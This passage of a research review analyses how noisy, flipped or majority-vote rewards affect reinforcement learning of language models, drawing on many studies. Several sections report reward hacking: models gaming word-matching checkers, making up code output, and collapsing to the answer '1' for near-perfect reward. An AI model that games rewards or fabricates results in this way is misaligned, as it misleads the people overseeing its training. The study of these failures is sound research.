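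The size of J differs between the two wrong groups of 16 from the discussion of reward errors. In one group, five of the 13 wrong samples gave the majority answer, so J is −5/13, or −0.38. In the scattered group, only two of the 15 wrong samples gave that answer, so J is −2/15, or −0.13.

J can be positive over a whole set of questions and still be negative on some of them. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the majority is right on 70, where 60% of the samples are right, and wrong on 30, where only 10% are right. If the wrong majority answer gets half the samples on those 30, the reward goes to 93% of right samples and 27% of wrong ones over the whole set, which gives a J of 0.66. Randomly flipping 17% of the rewards would give the same J, and the theory would then predict slower progress on all 100 questions. The consensus reward instead pushes the model toward right answers on 70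 questions and toward wrong answers on the other 30, where J is −0.56.

The model can still improve on some of the 30, because a negative J describes only the effect of a question's own reward. Training on other questions can outweigh that effect, as may have happened in Zuo and colleagues' AIME 2024 run, where most of the initial labels were wrong.

### Experiments with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks with randomly corrupted rewards. As predicted, accuracy on held-out tasks rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below. But after two passes through the data, accuracy was still lower with noisy rewards than with clean ones. Gupta and Joshi give the scores as 20.8 with clean rewards and, at a J of 0.3, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

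The formula may explain why the last two scores differ. Suppose 80% of a model's samples are wrong and J is 0.3. If all the labeling errors are false negatives, few samples get a reward, σ is 0.24 and J/σ is 1.26. If they are all false positives, σ is 0.43 and J/σ is 0.70. False positives therefore slow learning more than false negatives do on hard questions, where a model has the most to gain.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for whole questions, so that every right attempt got 0 and every wrong attempt got 1. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, versus 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed. Qwen2.5-3B also learned with 40% of questions flipped, but more slowly than the 7B model.

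The climb from 5% makes the noisy rewards look more informative than they were. Zuo and colleagues measured the same model at 60.5% on MATH-500 before any training, so the low starting score probably reflects the prompt and answer format more than the model's mathematical ability. Lv and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for using any of 40 stock phrases, such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers. It reached 70.2% before declining, only about two points below the run with 40% flips.

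Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit the theory. Flipping the rewards on 30% of questions gives a J of 0.4, which should only slow learning, but the model's accuracy on MATH-500 dropped to 0. Lv and colleagues blame its weaker reasoning, since it did much worse than the Qwen models even with clean rewards. Their use of PPO may have contributed, because PPO compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of the group's average. When all the attempts at a question are wrong, flipping their rewards changes nothing under GRPO, because the rewards are still equal, but PPO would reinforce every attempt. A weak model gets all its attempts wrong on many questions.

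In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short programming problems. They repeated each setting of their main experiment three to six times, and flipped all the test results for a group of attempts at once. Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of the score without flips at flip rates up to 20%, and 2 points below it at 30%. These averages are uncertain, and at 20% the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The best score was 8 points below the best score without flips at 40%, and 30 points below it at 50%.

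Flipping every label in a group reverses the sign of each advantage but doesn't change its size. In the earlier group of 16 with four rewarded samples, the advantage of each of the four would change from +1.73 to −1.73. If this happens on a fraction e of visits, the average advantage is 1 − 2e times its value without flips, so with 20% flips each of the four still has an average advantage of +1.04.

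The averaging works because Plesner and colleagues drew new flips every time a problem came up. With 48 problems per step and 260 steps, the model saw each problem about 33 times. At a flip rate of 20%, the rewards were reversed about 7 of those times, and the other 26 outweighed them. A model that strongly prefers a wrong answer would vote for it nearly all 33 times, so its errors would not average out.

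Flipping the rewards of individual attempts lowered scores more than flipping those of whole groups. At a flip rate of 10%, the best score averaged 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with group flips, compared with 0.900 with clean rewards. Only two runs used individual flips. Lv and colleagues had assumed that such flips could only slow learning and would barely affect the final result.

GRPO's normalisation may explain why flipping individual rewards does more damage than flipping whole groups. If a model gets a problem right 90% of the time and every reward is correct, the average advantage of right attempts is 3.3 higher than that of wrong ones. Flipping every reward in 10% of groups cuts this gap to 2.7. Flipping 10% of individual rewards also makes the rewards within each group more varied, so GRPO divides by a larger number and the gap falls to 2.1.

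In a small test outside programming, Plesner and colleagues trained the same model on GPQA questions. Its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards and to 60.3% with rewards flipped in 30% of groups. Clean rewards added only 6 points, so there was little gain for noise to reduce, and each setting was run only once.

They also replaced the program tests with judgements by other language models. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, even though the smaller judge accepted more than 90% of correct results. A judge's mistakes can depend on the program it is judging, so the model can encounter the same mistake repeatedly. These were single runs with judges that differed in several ways, but they suggest that results from random flips don't apply to errors that recur.

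### Wrong answers taken from the model itself

Rahman and colleagues tested errors more like those of a consensus reward. They replaced the gold label on some training questions with the model's own most common wrong answer. They tried this with seven combinations of model and subject, using 2,048 training questions in most cases. With up to 30% of the labels corrupted, test accuracy in most settings stayed close to the result with clean labels. With 50% or more corrupted, accuracy fell for Llama on mathematics and science and for Qwen on graph puzzles. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science even at 70%.

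The number of correct labels that remain may explain much of this tolerance. When 70% of the labels for 2,048 questions are wrong, about 614 are still correct. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight correctly labelled questions, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 30 points. Llama models needed at least 512 questions before they improved much on new ones, so they had fewer correct labels beyond what they needed.

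Llama also fitted the wrong labels almost as easily as the right ones. On mathematics, its training reward followed nearly the same curve at every level of corruption, so a developer watching only that reward couldn't have told a clean run from one with mostly wrong labels. Rahman and colleagues link this to memorisation. They had a language model judge whether the reasoning in each model's correct answers supported the final answer. On mathematics, Llama's reasoning did so much less often than Qwen's. The extra pretraining and fine-tuning that made a consensus reward work for Llama-3.2-3B also let it improve with 70% of its labels corrupted, but the fine-tuning alone did not.

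In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) concluded that wrong labels are much more harmful than earlier results suggested. Shao and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 24 points when it trained on wrong labels. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of those labels and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

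They then asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, and used a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge to compare the "wrong" labels with those lists. They checked samples by hand and then improved the judge's instructions. This process removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. The judge made no mistakes in the last sample of 100.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the cleaned set, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose. Average accuracy across the benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with clean training when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Training on wrong labels alone did no better than rewarding the model for putting an answer in a box. The model trained this way beat the untrained model when each had one attempt, but the untrained model scored up to 6.1 points higher when each had several. The training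 reward was 149% higher on average with wrong labels than with right ones, because the wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give.

Changing the algorithm didn't help much. Zhu and Kang tried, with half the labels wrong, five alternatives to standard GRPO, including one designed for noisy rewards, which they supplied with the true error rate. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below standard GRPO with clean labels.

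### Can both results be right?

For moderate error rates, the two studies may disagree more about wording than about results. If the loss grows linearly between Zhu and Kang's two figures, it would be about 3 points with 30% wrong labels. Because that is small next to a gain of 30 points, Rahman and colleagues could reasonably describe the result as close to clean, though it would be equally reasonable for Zhu and Kang to call it a measurable loss.

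Their claim that no level of noise is safe is weakest at low noise rates. Each year's AIME benchmark has only 30 problems, so one more wrong answer lowers that score by 3.3 points and an equally weighted average of five benchmarks by 0.7. Two or three more wrong answers would account for the whole loss at 10% noise. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the steady decline at higher rates.

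The studies differ more at 70% wrong labels, where the straight line gives a loss of about 7 points. However, "keeping its gains" is a lower standard than matching clean training, and Qwen's gains in mathematics are unusually easy to get. If a model can gain a lot from learning to present its answers properly, it can do so even when most labels are wrong. That would explain why Qwen held up on mathematics at 70% but got worse from 50% on graph puzzles, for which it had less relevant pretraining.

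Neither design reproduces the errors of a consensus reward, even at the same label error rate. Rahman and colleagues chose which questions to corrupt regardless of whether the model's majority answer was right. Suppose 12 of 16 samples give the right answer and two give the most common wrong one. If the wrong answer becomes the label, GRPO gives each of the 12 right samples an advantage of only −0.38, and future samples will still mostly be right. A consensus reward would have labelled this question correctly, because it makes errors only on questions where a wrong answer is already the most common.

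Random corruption and consensus labelling also leave different labels correct. When 30% of gold labels are corrupted at random, about 70% of the questions that the model usually gets wrong still have a correct label, which can teach it something it didn't know. Consensus labels are wrong on every question where the model's majority answer is wrong. A consensus reward with 30% wrong labels therefore contains less new information than a gold-labelled set with 30% of its labels randomly corrupted.

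Zhu and Kang tested the effect of human errors on much larger models. They took 600 questions from a dataset that asks models to turn ordinary questions into database queries, and found that 62% contained mistakes. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original version. Wrong labels therefore seem to harm larger models too, although human annotators may make different mistakes from those in a model's consensus answers.

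### Labels the model never produces

A wrong label does direct harm only if the model sometimes gives that answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label active if the model sometimes produces it and inactive if it never does. GRPO reinforces the samples that match an active label. When the label is inactive, every sample gets a reward of 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

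A wrong label can affect training even when the model rarely gives that answer. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 1% of the time, a group of 16 samples will include it about 15% of the time. When exactly one sample matches the label, its advantage is +3.87, which strongly reinforces that answer. This may be why random labels did so much damage in Zhu and Kang's experiments, where accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. They used labels such as a random whole number between 1 and 1,000, which a model will sometimes give by chance.

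Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. Inactive labels were strings the model was very unlikely to write. Active labels were wrong answers the model gave during training, so they changed as the model changed. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, where the untrained model averaged 24.8%.

| Share of labels corrupted | Inactive labels | Active labels |
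|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

The model still learned from the 80 correctly labelled problems when 90% of the labels were inactive, but it finished below its starting point when 90% were active. The scores don't fall smoothly, so differences of a point or two between neighbouring rows may be chance. The gap is clearer on three tests outside mathematics, where at 50% corruption the model scored 57.2% with inactive labels and 49.1% with active ones.

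A consensus label is always active, because it comes from the model's own samples. Results for labels that the model never produces are therefore weak evidence of the harm from a wrong majority. In the same study, a model trained with a consensus reward and no gold labels (TTRL) scored 36.9% on mathematics, about the same as one trained on gold labels with 30% active corruption.

Active wrong labels do less harm early in training than one might expect. Yang and colleagues corrupted half the labels and tracked the accuracy of the model's majority answers. Accuracy at first rose on both the correctly and the wrongly labelled problems, and the wrongly labelled ones fell behind only later. Learning to solve one problem evidently helped the model solve others, even those with wrong labels.

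The researchers turn this into a formula for the share of wrong labels at which the help from right labels no longer outweighs the harm:

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled questions, respectively. γ measures how much learning the right answer to one question helps with another. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 1, training can tolerate wrong labels on up to half the questions. If γ is 0.25, it can tolerate them on up to a fifth.

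The theorem behind the formula assumes that the model initially gives the right answer more often than the wrong label. That can hold when a researcher has corrupted the label, but not when the label is a systematic consensus error, because the wrong answer is then the one the model gives most often.

### Why no single threshold follows

The main results are as follows:

| Study | Model and task | Kind of error | Rate | Effect |
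|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, programming | Random | J = 0.3 | 14.6 to 16.0, against 20.8 with clean rewards |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Random, whole questions | 40% | 72.0%, against 75.9% with clean rewards |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Random, whole questions | 30% | Accuracy falls to 0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, programming | Random, whole groups | 20% | Within 1 point of clean |
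| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, programming | Random, whole groups | 40% | Best score 8 points lower |
| Rahman and colleagues | Most of seven model and subject pairs | Model's most common wrong answer | 30% | Close to clean |
| Rahman and colleagues | Llama, mathematics and science | Model's most common wrong answer | 50% | Accuracy clearly lower |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen, mathematics and science | Model's most common wrong answer | 70% | Gains remain |
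| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Model's own wrong answers | 10% | 1.5 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Model's own wrong answers | 100% | 9.8 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters, database queries | Human mistakes | 62% | 5.7 to 12.1 points lower |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | Answers the model never gives | 90% | 11 points above the untrained model |
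| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | Wrong answers the model currently gives | 90% | 3 points below the untrained model |

Some of the percentages are shares of questions with a wrong label, and others are the chance of reversing a group's rewards on any one visit. The effects also have different baselines. A model can lose 10 points relative to clean training and still be better than it was before training. A developer with no gold labels can't choose clean training, so the comparison with the model before training matters more.

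Even for one kind of error, the tolerable rate depends on the model and the task. Flipping the labels on 30% of questions barely affected one model and ruined another. On open-ended requests, Lv and colleagues found that training with a reward model that was 75% accurate worked almost as well as with one that was 85% accurate, but 65% was clearly worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Even a small number of mistakes can be dangerous if they follow a shared rule that the model can learn, and the error rate doesn't show whether they do.

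Most of these experiments also held the error rate constant. If 30% of frozen labels are wrong at the start of training, 30% are still wrong at the end, though a wrong label no longer affects training if the model stops giving that answer. Live labels change with the model, so they can get better or worse. They probably improved on AIME 2024, where the model's accuracy after training was higher than that of its initial labels. But Gupta and Joshi cite a majority-vote run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps.

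Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that it can matter a lot whether labels are fixed or come from a live majority vote. Qwen models kept their gains on science with 70% of the labels fixed at a wrong answer. With a live vote on the same subject, Qwen2.5-3B's gains were only temporary, because its answers converged on a single output.

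## Why errors shared across problems do more harm than random ones

Two sets of labels can contain the same number of mistakes and still train very different models. Wilson and colleagues argue that this happens because each training step combines many questions, so a wrong label matters to the extent that it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels. Their measurements on mathematics problems support this, but it remains a prediction for tasks that people can't check.

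### One update for many questions

For each question in a batch, the training program computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make rewarded samples more likely and the others less likely. It then adds up the gradients and changes the parameters once.

Because the questions share the same parameters, training changes the model's answer to each question mostly through the other questions in the batch. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient, so the other questions in a batch of 64 or 128 together outweigh it. A question's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that question for two Qwen3 models, and for 0.83% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a batch of 64.

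In the first batch of their main training run, Wilson and colleagues examined 76 problems on which the majority answer was wrong. They calculated that the update from majority labels would still make right answers more likely on 82% of them, because the rest of the batch outweighed the problem's own wrong label.

The harm from wrong labels depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. A hundred equal pushes in unrelated directions mostly cancel, so together they are only about ten times as strong as one push, rather than the hundred times they would be if they all pointed the same way.

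### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the update from majority labels into two parts, by comparing it with the update that gold labels would give on the same samples:

G_majority = (1 − β) × G_gold + E⊥

The shrinkage, β, is the fraction of the gold update that is missing. E⊥ is a push at right angles to the gold update, and the misdirection, R, is the length of E⊥ divided by the length of the gold update. If β is 0.1 and R is 0.3, the model moves 90% of the gold update's length in the gold direction and 30% of that length sideways.

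The cosine between two updates measures how closely their directions agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is

cosine = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

which gives 0.95 in the example. Shrinkage below 1 acts much like a lower learning rate. Misdirection is more serious, because it changes the model in ways that gold labels would not.

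For a batch of B questions, the misdirection is given by

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here ε is the label error rate, s_e is the typical length of the sideways error from one mislabelled question, and s_g is the typical length of one question's gold gradient. ρ_e is the average alignment between the errors from two mislabelled questions, and ρ_g is the average alignment between the gold gradients of two questions. Both alignments work like cosines.

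Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02, which is close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. The formula gives these values of R:

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Errors as aligned as the gold gradients (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The sum of unrelated errors grows only with the square root of the number of questions. Gold gradients share a component, so in large batches their sum grows almost in proportion to the number of questions, and the errors become small relative to it. But if the errors also share a component, their sum grows as fast as that of the gold gradients. A larger batch then can't reduce misdirection below ε × (s_e/s_g) × √(ρ_e/ρ_g), which is 0.30 in this example.

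A few related mistakes can therefore do more lasting harm than many unrelated ones. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong, a third of these errors come from the same misread convention, and any two errors from that third have an alignment of 0.3. The average alignment over all pairs of errors is then about 0.033, and R has a floor of 0.19. If 40% of the labels were wrong for unrelated reasons, R would have no floor.

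### Measuring how the errors add up

To test this, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every sampled response. They could then calculate the update under any reward by reweighting these gradients, without drawing new samples.

The two updates don't have to match perfectly for majority labels to be as good as gold ones. Even two gold updates differ if they come from different questions, and on these models their cosine was only 0.37 to 0.84. The researchers therefore split the questions into two halves and corrected for this noise:

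corrected cosine = X / √(YZ)

X is the cosine between the majority update on one half and the gold update on the other. Y compares gold with gold across the halves, and Z compares majority with majority. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X was 0.834, Y was 0.842 and Z was 0.831, so the corrected cosine was just under 1. The results for all five models, before any training, were:

| Model | Gold against gold | Majority against gold | Corrected cosine | 95% interval |
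|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 | 0.988 to 1.006 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 | 0.965 to 1.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 | 0.968 to 1.021 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 | 0.921 to 1.072 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 | 0.940 to 1.073 |

An estimated cosine can exceed 1, even though a true cosine can't. On average, then, majority labels and gold labels moved these models in almost the same direction.

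The errors also had very little in common. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment between gold gradients was 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The alignment between the majority-vote errors was 0.0004 and 0.0002, respectively, about the same as with a random reward.

An average this low rules out a single mistake behind most of the wrong labels, but a small group of them could still share one. If five of the 76 mislabelled problems shared a mistake, with an alignment of 0.1 between any two, they would raise the average over all pairs by less than 0.0004. That increase is too small to distinguish from the random reward, but the model could still learn the mistake.

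The main comparison also excludes questions on which all 16 samples were right or all were wrong, because gold labels give no gradient there. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 questions. A consensus reward can still train the model on questions it always gets wrong, and a task beyond its competence may have many of these. When Wilson and colleagues included all 256 questions, the corrected cosine was still close to 1, at 0.985, but misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

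### The same error rate with and without a pattern

The clearest test changes only the pattern of the errors. Using one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues flipped some gold rewards at random. They then flipped about the same number by a rule, which marked the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as right. The corrected cosine with the gold update was:

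| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips shrink the expected update to 1 − 2ε of its size but don't change its direction, which is why the middle column stays near 1. The length rule pushes the model towards short answers on every question, so its errors add up. At 31%, the cosine between the update and the gold direction is slightly negative. Errors perpendicular to the gold update couldn't cause this alone, so the shared errors must also have cancelled the entire gold update. The cosine also fell steadily under the length rule on the other four models.

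Real rewards fell between these extremes. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the responses and had a cosine of 0.997. Voting weighted by the model's confidence gave the wrong reward to 23.3% and had a cosine of 0.975. A reward model, which scores responses by the preferences it learned in training, had a cosine of 0.982. Rewarding length alone had a cosine of −0.415.

One control makes the result for majority voting less impressive. When the researchers used the answer from a randomly chosen response as the label, the cosine was still 0.961. Much of the gold update must therefore consist of things the model would learn from almost any vote. One of these may be writing answers that the program can extract. At the start of the Qwen3-4B-Base training run with gold labels, a third of the responses had no extractable answer, and both rewards give those responses 0.

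These figures describe single updates. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran full training on two models with faulty checkers. The task was adding and subtracting decimals, so the researchers always knew the right answer. Random errors mostly delayed learning, even when the checker rejected half the right answers or accepted a fifth of the wrong ones.

Patterned errors were often much more harmful than random ones. One checker accepted every response that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model just added "Certainly" to the start of its usual working, but when the word was "python" it began to write code that it couldn't run, then made up the output.

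To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how often a phrase appeared before training and whether responses containing it tended to be right. Rewarding a common phrase associated with wrong answers usually made the model collapse. If the phrase was associated with right answers, accuracy still rose but levelled off too early. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers tended to disappear. A habit must be common to decide a majority vote, so a bad one is unlikely to disappear by itself under a consensus reward.

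Another of their checkers accepted answers up to a certain distance above or below the right one. Allowing errors in only one direction halved the range of wrong answers it accepted but made the trained models worse, especially OLMo3-7B. The researchers suggest that the one-sided checker taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A developer who compared only the initial error rates would have chosen the worse checker.

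None of these checkers used a vote, and each kept the same fault throughout training. When the model being trained produces its own labels, the fault can grow as the model changes.

### How training on some questions corrects others

If nearly all of the change in a model's answer to a question comes from training on other questions, training can correct that answer even when the question's own label is wrong or missing. Sharpening the answer to each question separately could not do this.

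Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority labels for 20 steps and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training data. Before training, the majority answer over 64 samples was wrong on 66 of the problems. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66 (20%). Some majority answers would change by chance, so the researchers also split the trained model's samples into two halves and compared their majority answers. Of the 55 problems that one half got wrong, the other half got 4 right (7%). The majority answer also became wrong after training on 3 of the 68 problems it had previously got right, fewer than chance alone would predict.

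Formatting may explain some of the 13. In the matching run with gold labels, the share of training responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. If the same happened on the test problems, correct answers that the program had missed before would have started to count in the vote.

Other experiments have found less transfer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained three models on self-generated rewards. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it on only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

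He and colleagues found that even training a model on wrong answers can correct its answers to other problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of six MATH-500 problems for which the sample with the highest reward was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right.

This supports Wilson et al.'s account less than it seems to. He et al. rewarded the model's confidence rather than agreement with a majority. Each run used a single problem, so errors from different problems could not cancel out. The two test problems were also favourable choices. They were the two that the model had corrected when it trained on them directly, because its most confident sample was already usually right. Becoming more confident in general would have been enough to fix them.

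A second experiment by the same team comes closer to testing shared errors. They picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of 64 votes, then trained the model on them with a consensus reward. After the first 100 steps, none of the labels were right. The model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

There were almost no right labels to outweigh the wrong ones, so the gain must have another source. Wrong labels may teach some of what right labels teach. On questions where the majority was wrong, Wilson and colleagues found that the gradients from majority labels had an average alignment of 0.0093 with one another, slightly more than the 0.0066 among the gold gradients. Since the errors have almost nothing in common, most of what the majority-label gradients share must also be in the gold gradients. It could include useful habits such as finishing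 a solution and stating the answer clearly. But Qwen models can also improve when the reward is unrelated to correctness, so this experiment needs repeating with another model family and a random-reward control.

### Why gold labels still finish ahead

After 20 steps of training, maj@64 on MATH-500 was 0.845 with gold labels and 0.772 with majority labels. We might not expect this gap if each majority update points in the gold direction.

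Larger batches should remove unrelated errors, but doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap at step 10. Wilson and colleagues conclude that misdirection within individual updates doesn't explain the gap.

Shared errors may do more harm partly because small errors build up from one step to the next. The researchers measured the errors in nine successive updates and found an average cosine of 0.030 between the errors at two different steps, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. When they added the errors together, the total grew in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power 0.594, slightly faster than the power of 0.540 they found when they chose the sign of each error at random.

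That excess is small over nine steps but could matter in a longer run. If the cosine between steps stayed at 0.03, the shared part of the error would begin to outweigh the random part after about 33 steps (1/0.03). Many consensus runs last hundreds of steps. This is an extrapolation, and the cosine could rise or fall as the model changes.

On the training data, the gap between the consensus reward and true accuracy widened from 0.09 to 0.15 with majority labels but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 with gold labels. The model trained on majority labels was therefore giving some wrong answers more consistently.

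Zhu and Kang's longer runs made three passes through a fixed set of labels. The wrong answers differed from question to question, but models trained on them wrote responses 5.2% to 23.9% shorter than those of models trained on clean labels. Errors that look unrelated may therefore share a side effect, and repeating the same questions gives that effect more time to build up.

Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, only on mathematics, and didn't analyse the period after step 15, when the randomness of its outputs rose sharply. The cosine between the majority and gold updates on the same batch dipped to 0.81 at step 10 before recovering to 0.97 at step 20, and they have no explanation for the dip. They also compared raw gradients, but the optimiser rescales gradients during training, which could change their direction. Their results are strong evidence that majority labels can replace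 gold ones for a single update on this kind of problem, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for a whole training run.

### Where to expect shared errors

A model can make the same mistake in most of its samples for one question without repeating it on others. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that when a model's most common answer to a MATH problem was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of all the wrong responses. More samples would not correct such an error, but if each problem has its own common mistake, the errors can still cancel across a batch.

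Wilson and colleagues expect consensus rewards to fail where many people hold the same misconception. They cite TruthfulQA, a test of how far models repeat human falsehoods, but they did not measure gradients on it, and the result isn't obvious. A false belief about medicine and another about geography might push the model in unrelated directions, like two mistakes in algebra. The errors would be shared if both beliefs came from one habit, such as repeating whatever people most often say.

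Human crowds provide a clearer example. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. They probably knew that Philadelphia is a large, historic city and assumed it was the capital. Choosing a state's large, well-known city gives the right answer for Massachusetts (Boston) but the wrong one for Illinois (Chicago). If a model relied on this rule, majority labels would reward it for every state, including those where it fails, and the correct answers it gave for other states would make it harder to unlearn.

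Prelec and colleagues also asked art professionals to estimate the prices of 90 artworks. Expensive works are rare, so guessing low is sensible for someone who doesn't recognise a work. But when everyone does this, the vote counts the same assumption repeatedly. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, while the majority did so only 10% of the time. Because these mistakes all go in the same direction, a model trained on the majority's answers could learn to undervalue expensive art in general.

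A misread convention could have the same effect in technical subjects. Suppose a model always gives the usual textbook unit, as in some of the errors Liu's four models shared. If many questions call for a different unit, the wrong labels all reinforce the same habit. A biased method, such as an approximation that is always too high, would resemble the one-sided checker in Egashira and colleagues' experiment.

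The model may also prefer certain answers whatever the question, such as a particular letter or list position on multiple-choice tests. Hwang and Hwang's models ended up choosing the same letter for all 64 questions. This is the most direct evidence that a majority reward can amplify such a preference, although the set-up was artificial. For the other kinds of shared error, the prediction rests on evidence from human votes, faulty checkers and gradients from artificial flips. None of the experiments described here tests it by training a model on its own majority answers in a field full of shared misconceptions.

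### Can a vote reveal its own shared errors?

Prelec and colleagues found a way to correct some patterned mistakes without an answer key. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

To see why the method can work, suppose 60% of people would say Philadelphia is the state capital if it were not, and 90% would if it were. People know these two figures but not which case is true, so their predictions of the yes vote fall in between, at perhaps 75%. The actual yes vote is 60%, a majority but smaller than predicted, so the method chooses no. Compared with a simple majority vote, it cut errors by 48% on state capitals and by 21.3% across all 490 questions in the study.

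The surprisingly popular rule depends on an informed minority. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital also expect most others to say Philadelphia, which raises the predicted vote for the wrong answer. Language models often don't seem to have such a minority. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled 125 votes from five models on each question and found that neither majority voting nor the surprisingly popular rule reliably beat a single sample across four sets of questions.

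On a small set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the models' accuracy was only 5.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. On the other sets, the opposite answer did no better than chance, so this can't serve as a general rule. A developer would need correct answers to know whether to follow the signal or reverse it.

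An audit by experts is a more dependable way to find shared errors, because the experts can record why each wrong majority answer was wrong. In the earlier audit, 45 of 300 majority answers were wrong. If each had a different cause, a large and varied batch should cancel much of their effect. But if 15 of them came from misreading the same convention, the developer should expect the model to learn that mistake, and could check more questions of that kind before training.

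## Recognising collapse and deciding when to stop

An audit can find mistakes that a model already makes on many questions, but training with a consensus reward can also introduce a new mistake. In the extreme case, the model learns to give the same answer to every question, which earns an almost perfect reward even though nearly all of its answers are wrong.

### Two runs that ended with the answer 1

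Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO. Held-out accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then fell as the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. At 16 questions per step, the model had seen at most 9,600 of the 17,398 questions by the peak, so it was still on its first pass through the data. Memorising labels for repeated questions therefore can't explain the collapse.

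After 1,200 steps, the model answered three different problems with a few unrelated words or symbols and the final answer 1. One response was just "espionage" and a boxed 1. The same method also collapsed on the easier MATH problems after more than two passes, and on DAPO with the larger Qwen3-14B-Base.

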